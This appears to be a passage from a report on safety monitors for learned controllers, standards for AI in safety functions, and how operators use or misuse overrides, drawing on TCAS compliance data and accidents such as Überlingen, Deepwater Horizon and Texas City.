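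Now suppose the distance sensor stops sending readings when the obstacle is 50 meters away. The range of possible positions for the truck then grows every second. If the truck holds its speed, the nearest possible distance to the obstacle is 49 − 10.5t meters after t seconds, which falls to 12.5 meters after about 3.5 seconds. The monitor can wait that long for the sensor to recover before it has to brake, so the failure doesn't force an immediate choice between carrying on and stopping.

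Both calculations need a limit on the error, and nobody can prove one for a camera whose images are interpreted by a neural network. The network may misjudge the distance by 1 meter on nearly every image and then miss a pedestrian in dark clothing entirely. The monitor then treats the road as empty and approves every command. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, but that again means counting tests, with 3/p images for every claim. Runtime assurance moves the unproven part from the controller to the sensor without removing it. If the monitor uses the same camera as the network it is supposed to restrain, one missed pedestrian makes both fail.

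Sarah Dean and colleagues showed in 2020 how to widen the safety margin automatically by the size of the possible error in a learned measurement, which generalizes the 13.5-meter calculation. Their result depends on a known limit to the error. Steven Carr and colleagues (2023) dealt with machines that can't determine which of several situations they are in. Their method lists every situation consistent with the observations so far and forbids any action that would be unsafe in even one of them. This is safe if the true situation is on the list. But if the list grows too long, every action can end up forbidden, so the designers need to provide an action that is safe in all the situations, which the Dali lacked.

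Junwon Seo and colleagues (2025) studied machines that learn a model of the world from camera images. They found that a safety filter built on such a model could classify dangerous, unfamiliar situations as safe. Their filter therefore treats the model's uncertainty as a hazard to avoid, using a conformal threshold to decide how much uncertainty is too much. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter kept the robot away from hazards that had not appeared in its training.

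This applies the safety-preservation rule to a learned system, because missing evidence counts against carrying on. It works if the uncertainty estimate rises where the model lacks knowledge, but Hein's result shows that it may not. Similarly, Kim and colleagues credit this kind of safe control with rigorous results where engineers have a good model of the dynamics, but find weak formal support for long tasks that involve contact with objects. Chen and colleagues include monitoring a system's limits when it has only partial information about its situation among the problems for future research.

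A designer can still use runtime assurance when information is poor by giving the monitor its own sensor. A bumper switch, or a radar that measures only distance, provides much less information than the camera, but it fails for different reasons. Lowering β, the fraction of failures the two sensors share, matters more here than improving the camera.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have been slow to allow learned components into safety functions. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1, the least demanding, to level 4. Its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard strongly recommends statistical testing for conventional software at level 4, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

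In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. They fall short for the second, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gap. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. The report gives only guidance, and a follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. Car makers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It calls for an argument that the AI in a vehicle is safe and for continued checks after the vehicle is sold.

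For aircraft, the standards organization ASTM's practice for runtime assurance, F3269, lets designers use a function that is too complex to certify if a certifiable monitor and backup surround it. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, proposed detailed guidance on AI in November 2025, starting with AI that assists people or works alongside them and leaving systems with more authority for later. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, an outside body has to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, whereas manufacturers can declare many ordinary machines safe themselves.

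None of these documents gives designers a way to calculate how often a neural network will fail when called on to act, so none can support the claim at the start of this section, that a machine is right in 98 disagreements out of 100, if the machine is a neural network. They encourage designers to use the network for what it does well, such as noticing a pedestrian early, and to leave the final decision to something simpler. A network that can only request brief braking needs much less proof than one that can lock out the steering, because brief unnecessary braking does little harm and the driver can still steer.

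## What operators do when they may block or ignore the machine

Whether people should keep the power to block or ignore a machine depends on how they use that power. A driver who can still steer, for example, may steer wrongly. The fullest record of how people use this power comes from TCAS, whose advice airline pilots can ignore.

### Überlingen

The TCAS units on two converging aircraft coordinate their instructions, which pilots call resolution advisories, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If each aircraft moves at 1,500 feet per minute for 25 seconds, each covers 625 feet and they pass 1,250 feet apart vertically. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, they pass 625 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory, the vertical distance between them doesn't grow.

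The collision over southern Germany mentioned earlier happened on the night of July 1, 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were both at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling both, while his colleague rested. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

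| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | Tupolev begins to descend; in the same second, TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 34 | Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 33 | Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS wants a climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
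| 30 | Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order and places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, though it is on the left |
| 27 | Tupolev's pilot pushes forward again |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had reasons to keep descending. The controller had ordered them to descend seven seconds before TCAS advised a climb, so they were already on their way down. The controller then repeated the order, which must have sounded like confirmation, although he didn't know what TCAS had advised. The copilot who objected had no official role on that flight, and the instructor who overruled him was in command.

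The crew also had the other aircraft in sight almost a minute before the collision, and the navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The controller and their own eyes gave them information that TCAS lacked, but both misled them.

BFU found the international, national and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. According to Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, US rules already put TCAS ahead of the controller, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address conflicts between the two. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a trainee controller contradicted TCAS and two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet after the pilots saw each other in time.

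FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that the only procedure TCAS allows after an advisory is to follow it. ICAO's revised procedures of 2003 are nearly as strict. Pilots must follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, and must never maneuver in the opposite direction. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to an advisory must stop directing that aircraft. Pilots keep final authority and may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, for example by stalling it, but seeing the other aircraft or hearing from a controller no longer justifies refusing.

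### How often pilots follow the advice

*TCAS RA Not Followed*, from the European air traffic management organization EUROCONTROL, summarizes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. In the survey, pilots did not follow 15 percent of collision-avoidance advisories. The main reason, in 45 percent of those cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Pilots did the opposite of the advice in 6 percent of cases.

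Radar data show worse compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, taken from more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. It scored the responses in two ways. Under the strict method, a pilot complied if the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate.

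The strict method can be unfair to pilots. If TCAS orders a climb while an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute, a pilot who reacts in the standard 5 seconds and then pulls up at the standard rate will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute 8 seconds after the order. The strict method counts this standard response as a failure, so the lenient method requires only what the aircraft could have achieved.

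| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, lenient method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, lenient method | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| No response, opposite or excessive, lenient method | 13.6% | 17.9% |

The 13.6 percent is close to the pilots' estimate of 15 percent. The two sources may therefore differ mostly on pilots who respond weakly and probably count themselves as having complied. For advisories to climb or descend, the most urgent kind, correct responses never exceeded 33 percent by either method. When TCAS strengthened or reversed its first advisory, more than half of the crews responded incorrectly.

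The study does not establish how much danger this caused. Aircraft passed further apart when pilots complied, but too few poor responses sharply reduced the distance to support a firm statistical conclusion. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary revised in 2025, still relies on these figures and notes that the study didn't examine the pilots' reasons.

One likely reason is lack of practice. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, count one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year will get one about every nine years. Another is that many advisories are close to being false trips. Two-thirds of all advisories tell the pilot to level off, often when two aircraft are approaching correctly assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart. TCAS projects the current climb forward because it has no information that the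 pilot is about to level off.

The wording of the alerts has also confused pilots. Older versions announced "adjust vertical speed," and Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus pilot who responded by climbing much faster. The current version tells the pilot to level off. Even so, about 40 percent of responses to level-off advisories went the wrong way by the strict method, though Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that this method overcounts them.

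Some crews get no maneuver advice from TCAS. Over 14 days, 0.6 percent of airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS set only to warn of traffic, probably in most cases because someone had selected the wrong mode. On another 1.4 percent of flights, TCAS was not working, switched off or missing.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes a simulator study in which pilots complied fully in 68 percent of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but training helped. Flying the maneuver automatically also raised full compliance, but compliance fell sharply when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, perhaps because that maneuver looks wrong from the cockpit.

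Airbus offers two remedies for airliners in service. One eases the aircraft toward its assigned altitude to reduce needless advisories. The other helps the crew fly the advisory, or has the autopilot fly it if engaged. The second resembles the arrangement Inagaki suggested studying, since the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

Recent incidents show how TCAS helps when it works. On July 10, 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying toward each other at 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands. *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reports that after the alerts one descended 500 feet, the other climbed 400, and both continued safely. Later that month, *Anti-collision alarms sound in the cockpits of two Delta planes* (Cooper, 2026) described alarms in two jets at Atlanta after a controller directed one to turn in front of the other. *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*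 (Morast, 2026) proposes combining TCAS with the position reports that other aircraft broadcast, to give pilots more time.

Airlines have better figures from their own crews' flight recordings but rarely publish them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the lenient scoring method to its shared database in 2025 so that member airlines could use it in training.

### Deepwater Horizon

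On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico onto the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired. The explosions and fire killed 11 people. The rig had an emergency disconnect, which should have sealed the well and detached the rig from it, cutting off the fire's fuel.

BP's own investigation put the first gas alarm at about 9:47 p.m., the first explosion at about 9:49 and the attempt to disconnect at about 9:56, roughly seven minutes after the explosion. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the captain asked the offshore installation manager, who ran the drilling, for permission to disconnect, and got it. By then the underwater equipment supervisor had already pressed the button. The supervisor testified that when he told the captain what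 he was doing, the captain replied that they weren't disconnecting.

Under Transocean's rules, the installation manager was in charge during drilling and the captain in an emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010). The captain should therefore not have needed permission in an emergency, but nobody had made clear when command passed from one to the other. At a hearing, Transocean's rig manager ashore said he wasn't sure who was in command that night and had never thought to ask. Authority was no clearer within BP. Three days before the blowout, BP's manager for the well asked in an email, "What is my authority?", according to an inquiry report published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator.

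The confusion may not have changed the outcome. The control panel lit up as if the disconnect were working, but the supervisor concluded that the signal never left the panel, and BP's investigators thought the explosions had probably damaged the cables to the seabed. To be sure of cutting off the fuel, someone would have had to act in the two minutes between the first gas alarm and the explosion.

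The crew's earlier choices about the alarms mattered in those two minutes:

- The gas detectors sounded alarms on the bridge but did not automatically shut down the engines or close their air intakes. Several alarms sounded, and nobody shut the engines down by hand.
- The crew routinely set some gas detectors so that a detection appeared on the control panel without sounding an alarm.
- They had also bypassed a system that would have cut off electrical power when ventilation safeguards failed and gas might reach a source of sparks.

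*Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, was told the general alarm had been silenced because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he last complained about it three days before the explosion. Transocean defended the setting as deliberate, arguing that a minor fault at any one of hundreds of detectors could otherwise have woken everyone on the rig.

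The U.S. Coast Guard thinks shutting down the Deepwater Horizon's engines at once might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms, and faults Transocean for not training the bridge crew on when to do it. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* objects that a shutdown would also have stopped the fire pump and might have damaged the connection to the well. The National Academies explain that the rig had no moorings and used its own propulsion to stay over the well, so without engines it would have drifted while still attached.

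That is a fair argument against automatically shutting down everything at the first sign of gas, but a weaker one against automatically closing the air intakes or shutting down only the engines whose intakes had detected gas. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* describes the dilemma. If the crew inhibits the automatic action, a large blowout may overwhelm the people on watch, and if they don't, the computer may act when it shouldn't. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had chosen to rely on people but had not given them a procedure.

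### Bypassed trips and unanswered alarms

Chemical plant operators also bypass safety systems during routine work. In 2008 an explosion at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. Operators had bypassed an interlock that kept a pesticide out of a tank until the tank was hot enough to destroy the pesticide safely. They were wrong to do so, but the tank's heater was too weak to reach that temperature, and the plant could hardly have started without the bypass. Operators had become used to bypassing the interlock at every startup.

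Operators may disregard an alarm they are used to, or be unable to keep up when too many sound at once. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, a high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. as workers filled a tower. Operators routinely filled that tower past the alarm during startups, so they acknowledged it and carried on. About ten hours later the tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, about 25 a minute.

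Despite this history, designers often count on someone answering an alarm. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that a safety analysis may treat an operator as the cause of an accident, as a layer of protection against it, or as part of an automatic safety function. Analysts usually assume that an operator serving as a layer of protection will fail to deal with one danger in ten, a failure probability of 0.1. This figure comes from 2001 guidance by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, and applies to a simple, documented action with a clear signal and at least 10 minutes to act.

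The number has two sources. One is a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. Its standard curve gives the chance that a control room crew has failed to diagnose an abnormal event as 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten, 0.01 after twenty and 0.001 after thirty. These figures are largely expert estimates. The other source is a rule in the IEC's process standard that allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk to be claimed for a protection layer in the ordinary control system, where most alarms are. On the handbook's curve, the two minutes available on the Deepwater Horizon would be far too short to justify claiming that reduction.

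Small departures from these assumptions have large effects. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in 10 years, operators answer nine alarms in ten, and the automatic trip fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the vessel ruptures once in 10,000 years. If operators answer only half of the alarms, that becomes once in 2,000 years. If someone also leaves the trip bypassed for 18 days a year, or 5 percent of the time, its chance of failing rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, and the vessel ruptures about once in 340 years. (The figures are illustrative.)

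The 2016 edition of the standard therefore requires plants to set a maximum time for any bypass and to add other protection before continuing to run without the trip. This works only if operators record every bypass. At Bayer, they would have had to record one at each startup until somebody replaced the heater.

### Ways to build an override

Designers can do more than grant or refuse an override. They can make it harder to use wrongly than to use rightly.

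| Design | Example | What it prevents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | FMG Nicola's oil-pressure trip | A crew blocking a necessary trip | Every false trip |
| Button held down | Gas heater whose knob a person holds until the flame sensor warms up | An override that someone forgets to end | A deliberate mistake, or a taped-down button |
| Extra force | Steering wheel that stiffens | Accidental overrides | A determined mistake |
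| A few seconds to veto | Dali's 6-second cancel button | A late change of mind | False trips that the crew notices too slowly |
| Reset only after checks | Plant trip that stays tripped until someone resets it | A restart while the danger continues | A false trip that lasts until someone finishes the checks |
| Cancel on some signals only | Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants | Blocking the trips that matter most | Damage that the canceled trips would have prevented |

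Letting operators override a system by pushing harder suits cases where their effort shows what they want. After incidents in which A300 pilots and autopilots worked against each other, Airbus offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode with a push of about 15 kilograms. China Airlines had not yet fitted it to the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya in 1994.

A veto window mostly favors operators who respond quickly, whether or not they are right. If crews typically need 10 seconds to respond, with the spread assumed earlier, only about 23 percent would react within the Dali's 6 seconds. Such a window is useful when the crew expects the trip and has already decided what to do.

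A reset provides little protection if operators don't have to give a reason for using it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, paused when it detected certain faults, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times. Most pauses seemed harmless, so operators pressed the key routinely. The machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, in some cases after the operator had resumed treatment following a pause. The cooling rule adopted after Three Mile Island required operators to establish that it was safe to shut off emergency cooling before they did so.

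By canceling some signals and not others, designers can decide in advance what to sacrifice, which nobody had done for the Dali's crew. When an emergency starts the diesel generators at a US nuclear plant, the controls automatically ignore most of the engine's protective trips, because cooling the reactor matters far more than saving a diesel. Overspeed and a serious electrical fault in the generator still stop the engine, since either would soon destroy the generator anyway. During a routine test, all the trips work normally.

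A numerical example shows how much a check can be worth. Suppose 1,000 trips occur, 900 of them real and 100 false. Operators want to block half of the false trips and, mistakenly, 1 in 50 of the real ones. A check, such as confirming the reading on an independent gauge, lets through 80 percent of the correct overrides and only 5 percent of the mistaken ones. Using the losses assumed earlier for the plant and the ship:

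| | Saved by correct overrides | Lost to mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, free override | 50 | 1,800 |
| Plant, override after a check | 40 | 90 |
| Ship, free override | 1,000 | 1,620 |
| Ship, override after a check | 800 | 81 |

Operators at the plant should not be able to override the system, even with the check, because a missed danger there is 100 times as bad as a false trip. On the ship, overrides should be allowed only with the check. This result depends on the check being quick and independent. If the check takes longer than the time available, as on the Dali, operators effectively have no override.

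### Rescues that leave no record

Known cases in which overrides did harm include Three Mile Island, Überlingen and Bayer. Known rescues include Wally Schirra's decision not to eject from Gemini 6A and the crew who shut off MCAS the night before the Lion Air crash. Counting such cases can't show which outcome is more common, because accident files leave out most successes.

When an operator correctly blocks a false trip, the plant keeps running normally and nobody has a reason to investigate. Even if somebody does, it is hard to prove that the machine's action would have caused harm. The operator may also have broken a rule and prefer not to mention it. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite system's report of five American missiles was false and told his superiors so. The public learned about it only in the 1990s.

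Suppose operators' overrides prevent harm 100 times and cause it 10 times. If investigators write up every harm and one rescue in a hundred, the files will contain ten harms and one rescue. A reader would conclude that overrides are dangerous, even though they helped in 100 of the 110 cases.

But mistaken overrides that happen to end well also go unrecorded, and they may outnumber the rescues. By the lenient method, pilots failed to follow about 530 of the 1,176 advisories correctly, and none of those encounters ended in a collision, so accident files would not have included them. Many of those pilots probably thought they had judged the situation well, and the lack of a collision would have reinforced that belief.

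The radar study avoided both biases by counting every advisory, whatever happened next. A process plant could do the same for its trips, since its control system already logs each alarm, bypass and reset. Someone would then have to check whether the danger had been real for each override, including the many where nothing went wrong.
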